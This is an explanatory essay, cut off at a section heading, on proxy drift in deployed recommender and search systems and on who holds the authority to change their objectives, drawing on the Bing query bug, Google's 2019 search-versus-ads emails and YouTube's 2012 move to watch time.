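# Who may change a deployed AI system's objective when its metric drifts from its purpose

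## What a deployed AI system optimizes, and which decisions can change it

A deployed AI system is one that people already use, such as a search engine, a video recommender or a chatbot. Its operator wants a particular outcome, for example that people find what they need or enjoy what they watch. Server logs don't record that outcome, so engineers pick something they can count, such as comments, minutes watched or thumbs-up ratings, and build the system to maximize it. Whatever they build the system to maximize is its *objective*. The thing they count is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the outcome the operator wants. *Proxy drift* is a gap between the proxy and that outcome that grows after release.

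Once the gap between metric and purpose is wide enough to matter, someone has to change the objective of a system that may already serve millions of people and bring in much of the company's revenue. Product managers, safety staff and executives often disagree about who may make that change, partly because "the objective" can mean several things, which different people control.

### Outcome, goal metric and weights

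*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), based on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, separates four senses in which a company "maximizes" a number. The top level is a figure for the whole company or a large team, such as daily active users or revenue. The second is the figure a team tries to move over six to twelve months, measured against a group of users who do not get its new features. The third is the set of numbers staff read after a test of a week or two to decide whether to launch a change. The bottom level is the set of quantities inside the ranking formula.

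The upper three are *goal metrics*, numbers a team or company uses to judge success and decide what to launch. The fourth is part of the AI system itself. None of the four is the intended outcome, which is only a statement of purpose until somebody chooses a number to measure it.

If a company repairs only one of these, the others can lead it to undo the repair. Suppose engineers halve the weight on comments because threads have turned nasty, but management still judges the team by its comment count. The next proposal to raise the weight will do well in testing, and the team will have good reason to launch it. Cunningham observes in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often do have targets for short-run engagement.

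### The score and its weights

A recommender computes a score for each item it might show and puts the highest scores first. The standard form is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action on the item, such as commenting on it, and w₁ is the *ranking weight*, the multiplier for that action. Machine-learning models estimate the probabilities from past behavior, and people set the weights. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reproduces a formula of this kind from leaked TikTok documents, with terms for likes, comments, plays and playing time. X describes the score behind its For You feed in the same way. Production systems add more terms and adjustments for context, often hundreds of them.

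The weights in a feed's ranking formula can determine which post appears first. In an invented example, a feed scores two posts by their predicted chances of drawing a comment and a good survey rating, each multiplied by a weight. Post A, a quarrel about parking, has a 0.10 chance of a comment and a 0.30 chance of a good rating. Post B, a guide to mending a bicycle, has chances of 0.04 and 0.60. With a weight of 10 on comments and 1 on ratings, A scores 10 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.30 = 1.3 and B scores 10 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.60 = 1.0, so A ranks first. With weights of 5 and 2, A scores 1.1 and B scores 1.4, so B ranks first, although the users and predictions are the same. Only the ratio of the weights matters here, and A ranks first whenever the weight on comments is more than five times the weight on ratings.

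Employees choose the ratio. According to Milli and colleagues, they use *A/B tests* (experiments that give two versions of a system to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results), user surveys and their own judgment. They cannot set the ratio by calculation alone. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a company would need many large, long experiments to find the weights that best keep users over the long run, and could still test only a few of the possible combinations. Records of ordinary use are plentiful but misleading, because heavy users differ from light ones in ways the records do not capture.

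In the model that Milli and colleagues analyze, the best weight on a behavior for the user is proportional to how faithfully the behavior signals that the user values the item, divided by the variance of the system's prediction of that behavior. If a survey answer is three times as faithful a signal as a comment, but predictions of survey answers have six times the variance, the survey answer should get half the weight of the comment. To apply this result, someone must first decide what counts as value to the user.

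Developers make the same choice in systems that have no visible list of weights. Netflix's ranker in *GenRec* (2026) is a language model that engineers steer during training. Several reward models estimate how strongly a short-term action, such as playing a title, is associated with long-term satisfaction, and these estimates determine how much each training example counts. Chatbot developers use *reward signals*, which are sources of scores for training a language model by reinforcement learning and can include users' thumbs-up ratings. Deciding how much each signal should count is much like choosing the 10 and the 1 above, except that reversing the decision may require a new training run or a return to an older model.

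### Why proxies drift

The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", as quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. The familiar version is that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. In a deployed system, the collapse has three main causes.

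A metric can drift from its purpose simply because a system optimizes an imperfect measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a very simple model, M = G + ξ, where the measure M equals the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. A system that picks the items with the highest M gets items with a high G, but also items that merely have a high ξ. If ξ follows a normal distribution, the damage is slight, and further optimization mostly just achieves less than M suggests. If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than G, extreme discrepancies are common enough that, among the top values of M, a higher measure goes with a *lower* goal. Tests on ordinary items would miss this because it happens at the extreme. An internal Facebook analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues found a similar pattern. Among posts with very high reach, especially the top one or two percent,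 users called fewer "good for the world" and more "bad for the world" than average. A heavy-tailed discrepancy would produce that pattern, but other causes could too.

Publishers also learn what the formula rewards and make more of it. Clickbait headlines are the best-known result. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) classifies this as "adversarial" Goodhart, one of four types in a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Milli and colleagues find that such gaming need not hurt users. In their model, two rival producers put equal effort into manipulation, so their efforts cancel out, the ranking stays the same, and only the producers are worse off. But the model holds each item's true value fixed, so it does not cover a newspaper that writes worse articles to win comments.

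Employees can game a measure too. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which gathered the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, reports one participant's example. Past experiments might show that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, day-7 engagement will rise but will no longer predict day-60 engagement.

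The last cause is a change in who uses the system or what they use it for. Short tests over-represent very active people, and new users may respond differently, so a proxy that staff checked on last year's users can become inaccurate even if no one changes the system. People who started using a chatbot to draft emails may also later ask it about an illness, and a rating that tracked good drafting may not track sound medical advice.

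### How staff notice

The most convincing evidence of drift comes from long-running holdouts, which are randomly chosen groups of users whom the company keeps on a different version for months or years. Facebook once removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for such a group. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Anyone who saw only the first month's results would have concluded that the quality terms reduced engagement.

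Reversals like that seem to be unusual. Most of the experts convened by Sigerson and colleagues did not regard them as a common problem, and a Netflix review of 200 A/B tests found that the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 percent of cases. This is somewhat reassuring for companies that typically test for between three days and three months, but less so for proxy drift, because the experts named changes to content quality as one area where reversals cluster. They also conceded that systematic public evidence is scarce. Teams tend to stop tests with very large effects early, and few companies run many long tests.

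Surveys are faster. They reach a random sample, including people who never comment or complain, and platforms can use them to ask directly about the outcome, such as whether a post was worth someone's time. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used surveys about individual items. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, looking more widely, calls the use of surveys as recommendation signals "far from pervasive", so the companies at the workshop may have been keener than most to use them. Survey answers vary with the wording, and one platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between the answers its model predicted and the answers people gave. Questions about satisfaction with a whole platform are even harder to use, because most ranking changes affect the answers too little to detect.

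Complaints cost nothing to collect, but on most platforms only a few percent of users ever hide or report items, and some of them do it to hurt a rival. The remaining option is expert testing. Google Search pays raters to judge results against written guidelines, and AI developers ask experienced testers to try a new model before release. Testers can notice a fault that no existing metric covers, but they may then have no number to weigh against a favorable A/B test.

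### Who may do what

After noticing drift, designers still have to change the system. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) examines how companies have altered large recommenders and finds that they followed the same steps each time. Designers notice a bad outcome and name it, as with "clickbait." They then make it detectable by computer, usually by training a classifier on examples that people have labeled. Finally, they adjust the system, which they can do in training, at launch (by preferring changes that improve the new measure), or during serving (by removing or demoting items). Stray, Vendrov and colleagues criticize this process because it is reactive, often starting only when a problem is widespread, and because it favors problems that the designers and their social circles happen to see.

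In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked on large recommenders, describe seven steps for a hypothetical team that wants its news feed to carry more political diversity. The team first looks into unintended consequences. It then develops a metric, considers several product designs and builds one. Next it tests the change and argues for it inside the company. If diversity has gone up while engagement has gone down, the internal stakeholders negotiate over whether the trade is worth it. After launch, the team sets a *guardrail metric*, a number that later changes must not worsen beyond a set limit, so that another team does not reverse the gain unnoticed. Finally, it monitors for software faults, changes in the user base and signs that the metric no longer reflects the idea it was meant to measure.

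Several separate rights are at work in that story:

- to propose a change to the weights, the reward signals or a metric;
- to approve it at *launch review*, the step at which named people accept or refuse a change before it reaches all users;
- to block it, a right that may belong to someone who cannot approve anything;
- to *roll back* a live system, that is, to return it to an earlier version;
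- to set the goal metric, along with any guardrails;
- to demand *escalation*, which passes a disputed decision to someone with more authority.

A company can give each of these decisions to a different person, and how it divides them matters. Drift appears after release, so a safety team that can only block launches has no direct control over a system that has drifted since its last launch. Rollback works well when a recent change caused the harm. It does little when publishers have adapted or users have changed, because the earlier version would face the same publishers and users. In those cases somebody has to propose a new objective, which will be judged by whatever goal metric is in force.

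Software agents, as well as people, can now propose changes to a deployed system's objective. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at YouTube that run on Google's Gemini language models. One agent devises changes, including new definitions of the reward, and scores them on past data. Another selects the promising ones, tests them on live users and monitors guardrails. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the final metrics. One reward definition from this process raised the main metric for one part of YouTube by 0.17 percent and the site-wide metric by 0.05 percent, and the team launched it. The agents run about 100 experiments a week, compared with roughly one to ten when engineers worked by hand, so the people who still approve changes have far more to review.

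### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied in other settings whether a reviewer in that position really decides anything. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines *formal authority* as the right to decide and *real authority* as effective control over decisions. The theory covers organizations in general, with examples ranging from boards and managers to thesis advisers and students.

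In the model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project from a list, or none. At first, all the projects look alike to both of them. The superior investigates and, with probability E, learns exactly what each project would bring; otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate does the same and succeeds with probability e. The superior has formal authority, so if she is informed, she picks her own favorite, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favorite and she approves it. If neither is informed, they carry out no project.

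The subordinate's proposal therefore decides the matter with probability (1 − E)e. If E = 0.2 and e = 0.7, his proposal decides in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of cases. Although the superior may overrule him on everything, she makes her own choice in 20% of cases. In the remaining 24%, there is no project.

The result rests on strong assumptions. Each party learns either everything about the projects or nothing, and one party's chance of learning is independent of whether the other succeeds. The subordinate does not respond to monetary incentives, and no contract can describe the projects in advance. At least one project is so bad that an uninformed superior would rather do nothing than choose blindly. Most importantly, the subordinate's favorite project gives the superior, on average, a fraction α > 0 of what her own favorite would, so she approves it when she is uninformed.

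With proxy drift, α is the assumption to worry about. Giving comments more weight may improve a team's metric while harming the purpose of the product. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a related case, in which one of the serious projects would lose the superior money and the subordinate can document what he knows. She should withhold approval until he produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. A launch review applies this remedy when it refuses any change that arrives without survey results or a safety evaluation.

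The probabilities can also change. A superior with too many subordinates learns less about each proposal. If E falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and e stays the same, the subordinate's share rises from 0.56 to 0.63. In the model, e would rise as well, since he works harder when she is less likely to overrule him. Urgency has a similar effect, because the superior checks less carefully when a product will soon go out of date. On this reasoning, a hundred machine-made experiments a week would shift real authority toward the people or systems writing the proposals, unless the reviewers' capacity grew too. Adding more superiors with vetoes can weaken the subordinate's authority, because conflict among them makes a veto more likely, or strengthen it, if he can play them off against one another.

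The model also bears on who reports drift. Suppose the subordinate has early information that would make the superior's inquiry easier. If she then becomes informed, she will choose her favorite project, which is worth to him a fraction β of what his own favorite is worth. He gains by telling her only if β is greater than e. With e = 0.7, he keeps quiet unless her favorite is worth more than 70 percent as much to him as his own. Staff who see a proxy failing, and expect management to scrap the metric they depend on in response, are in roughly his position.

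Rollback resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and a superior can stop him afterwards. She does so only when the loss from his choice exceeds the loss from reversing it. Rolling back a live AI system may take little engineering work, but it can also bring lost revenue and public embarrassment, and the prospect of these can make a moderate amount of harm look tolerable.

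Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority In Organizations*, argue that formal authority resides only at the top and cannot be delegated, because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. If they are right, a safety team's veto lasts only as long as the chief executive tolerates it. Aghion and Tirole allow for exceptions where a contract, a corporate charter or the law gives someone a right that the superior cannot take back. Whether such a right protects a safety team's veto has to be checked company by company.

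It is hard to find out who actually makes these decisions. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, and correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect to lose. Outsiders rarely have the records for such a count. Stray, Halevy and colleagues found "little public documentation of the actual processes" by which companies build values into recommenders, and Cunningham and colleagues wrote two years later that much of the practice remains private. Companies publish more about how their ranking systems work. Meta describes the types of signals and prediction models that rank Facebook's feed. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported for a Russian security news site that X went further on 13 August 2026 and released its working ranking weights, which count copying a link to a post forty times as much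 as liking it. The weights don't show who proposed that ratio, who objected or who made the final decision. Public evidence about such choices comes mostly from leaks, court filings, memoirs and the explanations companies give after something has gone wrong.

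## Search engines: when more queries meant worse results

A search company has good reasons to count queries, since more queries usually mean that more people are using the product, and each one is another chance to show advertisements. But people who get poor results often search again, so the count can also rise because the search engine has become worse. At Microsoft, a software bug made this problem obvious, and the people who ran experiments worked out a better test for deciding which changes to launch. At Google, the search and advertising sides argued about the problem in early 2019.

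### The Bing bug

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test on Microsoft's Bing in which a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent because people had to search again to find what they wanted. Revenue per user rose by more than 30 percent because people clicked on more ads, which looked relevant by comparison.

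Bing's president and key executives set query share (Bing's share of all searches) and revenue per search as two of their top long-term goals, and many project teams had incentives to raise them. The bug looked like a great success by these metrics over the length of an experiment. Kohavi and colleagues compare it to a shop that raises its prices, which earns more at first and then loses customers to its competitors.

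They explain the result by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so an experiment can change only sessions per user and queries per session. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back. Queries per session should generally fall, because people who find the answer at once don't need to search again. But people also stop searching when they give up, so Kohavi and colleagues want fewer queries per session only if users complete their tasks.

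As an invented example, suppose the average Bing user has 10 sessions a month and makes 2 queries in each, for a total of 20. A bug then makes the results worse. Users now need 2.3 queries per session, and a few start going elsewhere, so sessions fall to 9.7 and total queries rise to 22.3. A team judged on queries would report a gain of about 12 percent, while a team judged on sessions would report a loss of 3 percent. If users kept making 2.3 queries per session, the first team would keep reporting a gain until sessions fell below 8.7, when Bing would have lost 13 percent of its visits.

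### A test agreed in advance

Kohavi and colleagues recommend that search companies never use distinct queries alone to judge experiments. They recommend an *overall evaluation criterion* instead, a measure of success that a company agrees on before running experiments and then uses to decide which changes to launch. It can be one number or a weighted combination of several. Ideally it would reflect how much a customer will be worth to the company over the years, but a two-week test can't measure that, so the company has to find short-term metrics that predict it. At Bing, sessions per user became a key component of the criterion.

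Bing also kept revenue in its criterion, weighing it against sessions per user and several other measures of user experience, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of the later textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. Kohavi gives an example there of why both are needed. A new layout for ad titles set off an automatic alert because its revenue was suspiciously high. Such alerts usually point to a serious fault, but this gain was real. The layout raised Bing's revenue by 12 percent, or more than $100 million a year in the United States, without significantly worsening the main measures of user experience. Revenue alone would not have distinguished the layout from the bug, since both increased it.

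Companies that lack such a criterion can be slow to undo a bad decision. Linden (2012) recalls that pop-up ads at Amazon won their A/B tests because they raised revenue in the very short term. The ads stayed on the site for months, until staff could show that they made customers unhappy and cost Amazon money.

Kohavi and colleagues do not say who at Microsoft had the authority to adopt or change the criterion, or whether an executive had to approve its adoption or could have reversed it. They write that "we" tried to derive one for Bing, which suggests that specialists in experiments proposed it. They attribute the goals of query share and revenue per search to the president and key executives, and they still call query volume the long-term goal for search. The specialists seem to have changed how Bing judged experiments while the executives kept their own goals.

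### How to test a metric

A company needs some evidence for a new metric before using it to decide launches. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2024) discuss two basic requirements in *What Matters in a Measure?*, drawing on their work on search measurement at Microsoft. A metric is valid if it tracks what the company cares about, and sensitive if it moves detectably when a change has a real effect. Queries per user was very sensitive to the Bing bug, but it moved in the wrong direction.

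One way to validate a new metric is to check whether it would have led to the same conclusions as past experiments whose results people already trust. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) does this for SSR, a candidate metric for search pages with AI-generated answers, where people may leave satisfied without clicking. It compares SSR with sessions per user in 12 experiments where sessions per user had changed significantly. The two metrics agreed in seven experiments and disagreed in one, and SSR was inconclusive in the other four. If SSR were no better than a coin toss, it would agree in at least seven of the eight conclusive cases only about 3.5 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but eight cases is a small sample. SSR also showed significant effects about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user. The company now uses SSR alongside its older success metrics,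 and reviewers look for cases that need more checking.

The trusted verdicts are essential because comparing two metrics can show where they disagree, but someone still needs an independent reason to believe one of them. For example, *Behavior-based evaluation of session satisfaction*, a 2018 paper on search at Baidu, describes a model that judged whether users were satisfied more accurately than human annotators did. Its developers then compared it with three older click-based measures on randomly chosen A/B tests.

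Engineers can test a metric by making the product worse on purpose. They might push the best result down the page for a small group of users, or slow the page down, and then check that the metric falls as it should. The Bing bug was an accidental test of this kind, and both queries per user and revenue per user failed it. The method works best when nobody would dispute that a change is harmful. It helps less with a change that makes search quicker for some people and more confusing for others.

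### Google's argument over queries

In early 2019 Google was settling its company goals, and one draft goal was 2 percent more commercial queries, meaning searches by people who may want to buy something. In the email thread *Getting ridiculous*, Gomes, Fox and Thakur (2019) discussed whether to accept it. Ben Gomes was head of Search, Nick Fox was its head of product, and Shashi Thakur led a large part of its engineering. The emails became public in the US government's antitrust case over search, which went to trial in 2023.

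Thakur compared search to a shopping mall. Each store is a "journey", meaning a task the user wants to complete. Each product the shopper looks at is a query, and each purchase is a click on an ad. If a mall helps people find things quickly, they will look at fewer products per visit but may come back more often. This is much the same reasoning as Bing's. Thakur's team wanted to measure journeys per daily user instead of queries, but the metric was still in development.

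Fox tried to explain the advertising team's view by comparing Google to a factory, where that team would be responsible for the price of the widgets and Search for the quantity. The advertising team committed to concrete targets and felt that Search was not doing enough to raise the quantity. Fox thought this was true, because Search was not trying to maximize revenue. He still preferred his own team's approach, and remarked that the advertising team's methods had produced strong revenue growth but also two and a half screens of ads on mobile searches.

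Google's finance staff had separately asked Search to raise its target for daily desktop users in the United States and Germany by a few million. Thakur refused to commit to the higher target because no adjustment to the product could deliver a precise number of users. He asked whether they could talk to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. "There was a good reason our founders separated search from ads," he wrote. No email in the thread shows that anyone took the matter to Pichai.

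A colleague, Ellen West, then asked for the query growth numbers to be taken out of the company goals because she worried that a leak would raise investors' expectations. The 2 percent figure was removed for that reason rather than on its merits. The goal became better experiences for shoppers and more diverse journeys. Jerry Dischler, a senior advertising executive, was unhappy with the change, and Fox still thought Search needed an agreement with the advertising team.

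On 5 February 2019, Dischler and a colleague declared a "code yellow", Google's term for a problem that needs urgent attention. Their announcement, *Search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), gave three causes of weak revenue: slow growth in queries, late launches of features that would earn money, and weakness among some advertisers. They wanted someone from Search and Chrome, Google's browser, to find out what was wrong with queries. The emergency would end once revenue had met its forecast for at least a week and the year's revenue launches were on track. The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023) reports that it lasted seven weeks and that engineers from both teams had to change jobs to work on it.

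The next day, Gomes told Fox and Thakur that search was "getting too close to the money". He thought it was good to aspire to more queries and more users, and fine for his team to investigate lost queries, but he didn't think the team should help with lost revenue. He added that he could be persuaded either way.

The disagreement got sharper when the code yellow ended in March. Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, wrote to Gomes that engineers had rescued the quarter by raising revenue per thousand searches, but that queries were still weak and the annual plan would need "drastic steps on the query side". Gomes drafted an annoyed reply and sent it to Fox and Thakur. He wrote that most of Search's new staff had already gone into growth projects. He said his team could easily raise queries for a while in ways that were bad for users, and that if the company wanted to do that, they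 should discuss it. Even if everyone promised to avoid the obviously bad methods, he argued, making queries a metric would have a "subtly bad effect" on launch decisions.

That last objection applies to more than the Bing bug. A company can refuse to ship a bug, but a launch metric also influences hundreds of small, defensible choices. If two versions of a page are about equally good, the one that produces slightly more queries will always score higher on the metric.

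Gomes described what followed in his October 2023 testimony, recorded in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). He did not believe he had ever sent the draft to Raghavan. They did "come to an understanding", though he couldn't remember whether this happened in a meeting. Google adopted a metric called semantic user needs, which groups similar queries from one visit and counts them as a single need. Searching for "costume" and then for "Halloween costume", for example, counts as one need. Better results could now reduce queries without lowering the metric, and a bug like Bing's would raise it much less when people rephrased their searches. The fix is incomplete, though. If the grouping stops at the end of a visit, a person who gives up and tries again the next day counts as having two needs.

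### A worse browser that brought more searches

Pressure to increase queries continued elsewhere in Google after Search got a new metric. In *Important SQV Update*, an email thread from late April and early May, Dischler (2019) asked the Chrome team to consider rolling back a change it had made seven months earlier to the address bar, which people also use to search. All the teams involved, including advertising, had approved the change before launch, and it had reduced queries by about as much as everyone expected.

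Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, at first agreed to undo the change. He then asked to hold off because his team had found other ways to increase queries, two of them ready to go live the next day. He reminded the others that they all agreed the rollback would be worse for users. Chrome had also tested the rollback by removing the new features for some people. Queries went up, and some of those people reported the old version as a bug.

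This was deliberate degradation of the kind that can discredit a metric, and the result was much like Bing's, but it did not settle the disagreement. Fox agreed that the newer version was better but doubted that it mattered much to people's experience of Chrome, and he thought the lost revenue was large. Dischler's argument was financial, and he never claimed that more queries meant happier users. He wrote that Google was about to miss its plan for a second quarter, which would make the sales team miss its quota and hurt the share price. He asked how badly his colleagues wanted to hit their numbers, and whether it was "worth reconsidering a rollback".

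Sabharwal seems to have held the decision for the time being. He copied in Hiroshi Lockheimer, a more senior executive who might have to defend his position or want to veto it, and offered to review the rollback again with the others in two weeks. The thread ends before they decide. But Sabharwal had already conceded that, knowing what they now knew, his team would probably not have launched the address bar changes until it could balance them with others that brought in more queries. The Chrome team was in effect treating query volume as a guardrail metric, even for changes it considered good for users.

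### How Google answers its critics

At the trial, the US Department of Justice presented the code yellow as "A Call For More Revenue". In a 2024 article, the writer Ed Zitron went further, arguing that Raghavan had pushed Gomes out and made Google's results worse to earn more from ads. Google rejected this in a statement to Search Engine Roundtable. It said that its advertising systems do not affect the unpaid results, and that its March 2019 ranking update, like all such updates, was meant to improve quality. It also pointed to Gomes's testimony that the advertising team wanted users for the long run too, and that Search could not increase queries without doing a better job. Gomes testified that he had mentioned turning off spelling correction only as an example of something Google would never do.

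Zitron replied in *In Response To Google* that the issue was advertising executives' influence, regardless of what the advertising software did. The emails support him on this. Advertising leaders started an emergency that took up Search engineers' time, and Dischler wrote in May that Search was helping to speed up a new mobile layout that would bring in a lot of revenue. This is hard to reconcile with Dischler's testimony that the team responsible for unpaid results "operates independently", unless the independence covers only ranking.

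Zitron's evidence that Google made its rankings worse is much weaker. He relies on outside observers who noticed that many of the sites that gained in March 2019 had lost in earlier updates. That could mean Google had relaxed its standards or corrected earlier mistakes, and one of the journalists he cites thought a true rollback highly unlikely. He also reads Dischler's request as a sign of willingness to roll back changes in search, but the rollback being discussed was in Chrome. Raghavan replaced Gomes as head of Search in 2020, but none of these emails explains why.

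Gomes's testimony also needs some caution. He testified as a witness for Google more than four years later, and his claim that Search could not raise queries without improving conflicts with his own draft, where he wrote that it easily could. The draft is probably the better guide to what he believed in 2019, but it is evidence of what he feared and does not show that anyone at Google raised queries that way.

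### What a test can settle

The people arguing at Google already had the kind of evidence that changed minds at Bing. They knew that better searches could mean fewer queries, and Chrome had an experiment to prove it. They disagreed about how much Google should give up for users in a quarter when revenue was short. Search could decline a target and the advertising team could declare an emergency. Neither seems to have been able to give the other orders, so they bargained, and only someone in charge of both could have imposed a decision.

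Microsoft had to answer the same question, because a criterion that includes both revenue and sessions per user needs a weight for each. However, Microsoft could choose the weights before it knew which team would gain from them. A rule made in advance is harder to get around in a bad quarter, as long as the executives who are short of revenue cannot rewrite it.

Such a rule also depends on people agreeing about the past. SSR passed its test by matching sessions per user, so if sessions per user is wrong about some kinds of change, SSR may be wrong about them too. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* acknowledges that agreement between the two does not prove that either one measures satisfaction. Thomas and colleagues warn that choosing a metric locks in a definition of a good system. Their example is TREC, a series of public evaluations for search research, which rewarded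 systems for finding documents on the right topic but not for finding credible ones. Researchers got better at matching documents to topics and did little work on credibility.

Whoever decides which old experiments were successes therefore has considerable authority over later launches. It hardly matters who labels an obvious bug. But if Google had used Chrome's address bar change to test a new metric, whoever labeled the change would have ended up with a metric that matched his own view of it. Sabharwal would have labeled it a success because it was better for users, while Dischler, who wanted the lost queries back, might well have labeled it a failure.

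## YouTube: from views to watch time to satisfaction

YouTube, which Google owns, has changed its recommender's objective several times. In 2012 it replaced views with watch time. It later added satisfaction surveys, and in 2019 it began to limit recommendations of videos that came close to breaking its rules. The engineer Cristos Goodrow proposed the switch to watch time and has since described it in interviews, a book chapter and a company post. His account is unusually detailed, but he has a stake in remembering the switch as a success.

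### Why YouTube gave up on views

Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in 2011, the year YouTube launched a machine-learning system that maximized views. Views rose sharply and everyone was pleased. But he told Tandon in an interview for Businessworld that his team then looked at individual sessions and found that some with more views seemed to be the worst for viewers. One user had searched for a boxing match and clicked on a video with an enticing picture, but it showed someone talking about the fight. He clicked on four videos before he reached the match. Each click counted as a view, so the system had learned to show him videos that kept him from the one he wanted.

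A bug at Bing had produced much the same pattern, but YouTube's system was not malfunctioning. Uploaders had also noticed what the system rewarded, and some, known as the "Reply Girls", gamed the recommendations with irrelevant videos. In a WNYC Studios interview about them, Goodrow argued that measuring watch time would expose videos like theirs.

In September 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". *Stretch* (Wojcicki and Goodrow, 2018), a chapter of John Doerr's *Measure What Matters*, lists the objections he faced. Google Search tried to send people to the right page as fast as possible, so trying to keep them on YouTube longer looked like heresy. Views, the critical metric for users and creators, would fall. Revenue would fall too, at least at first, because YouTube showed ads only before videos started, and people would start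 fewer videos.

Goodrow argued his case with an invented example. Someone asks YouTube how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it in a minute. Another is ten minutes long and full of jokes, and the viewer may or may not be able to tie one at the end. His colleagues from Search wanted to rank the short video first, but he wanted the long one. He held that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a long video than all of a one-minute video. This weakens his argument, because if more minutes mean more happiness by definition, no evidence could show that people watched more without being happier.

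He won after six months. *Stretch* does not say who gave the final approval. Salar Kamangar was chief executive at the time and had handed day-to-day leadership of the technical side to Shishir Mehrotra, so one or both of them probably gave it. About a week before the launch, YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) warned creators that view counts would change. It also said the system would still use clicks, so the recommender never ran on "only watch time".

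The new version went live on 15 March 2012. Views fell by about 20 percent in one day, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Tandon's figure is "almost 20 per cent", and YouTube's *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), written by Goodrow, describes an immediate drop of 20 percent. The three accounts agree, but all of them come from Goodrow. Still, YouTube has stood by the number for years, and it seems unlikely to have invented an unflattering one.

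If views fall 20 percent, the average view must last 25 percent longer to keep total watch time level. Goodrow told Business Insider that he swung between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising. Some creators phoned to say that YouTube must be broken. One, whose videos Goodrow considered misleading, had quit his job to make them and said he could no longer pay his mortgage. *Stretch* calls the expected loss of revenue "significant" but gives no figure.

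### A billion hours a day

Eight months later, in November 2012, YouTube turned its new metric into a target. At a leadership meeting, Mehrotra told Goodrow and a few others that he was about to announce a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day, and asked them when they could reach it. They thought 2015 was too soon and 2017 sounded odd, so they settled on the end of 2016 just before he went on stage. Efrati, in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*, attributes the goal to Kamangar and his lieutenants.

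The goal required tenfold growth in four years, or about 78 percent a year. When Susan Wojcicki took over as chief executive in February 2014, growth had dropped well below that rate, and Goodrow showed her 46 slides about it. His name appeared next to "one billion hours" at every weekly staff meeting, with a colored bar for progress. He had told Mehrotra that he would resign if they missed the deadline. By 2016 engineers were looking for changes that might add as little as 0.2 percent to watch time, and they found about 150 that year. If each had added exactly 0.2 percent, they would have raised watch time by about 35 percent. YouTube reached a billion hours in October 2016.

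A target like this makes its metric hard to revise. YouTube had reserved network capacity through 2016 based on the forecast, and Wojcicki had to defend that reservation to Google's server group soon after she arrived. Goodrow writes that she was free to go back to views, choose a revenue goal, or add other goals of equal weight, but that any of these would have made YouTube miss the deadline. Acting on evidence that watch time was a poor proxy would therefore have meant abandoning a promise after more than a year of work. Wojcicki calls the goal "a religion at YouTube" and says she feared it could do harm if managed badly, but she kept it.

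Wojcicki noticed that a new viewer counted the same toward the goal as a teenage boy who started watching twice as much, because daily watch time is the number of viewers multiplied by the average time each watches. She wanted new viewers, partly because advertisers did.

The target also made it harder to launch any change that reduced viewing. After it was set, Goodrow writes, "we never did anything without measuring impact on watch time", and staff had to build a consensus before launching something that might slow progress. They still launched some of these changes. For example, YouTube stopped recommending trashy tabloid-style videos, such as one whose picture showed a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks this had reduced watch time by half a percent, enough to cancel two or three of the engineers' small gains, and a company that judged launches only by a three-week test would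 have rejected the change. After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than before. Goodrow's 2021 post puts the gain at 0.5 percent over two and a half months, apparently for the same change.

### Adding satisfaction

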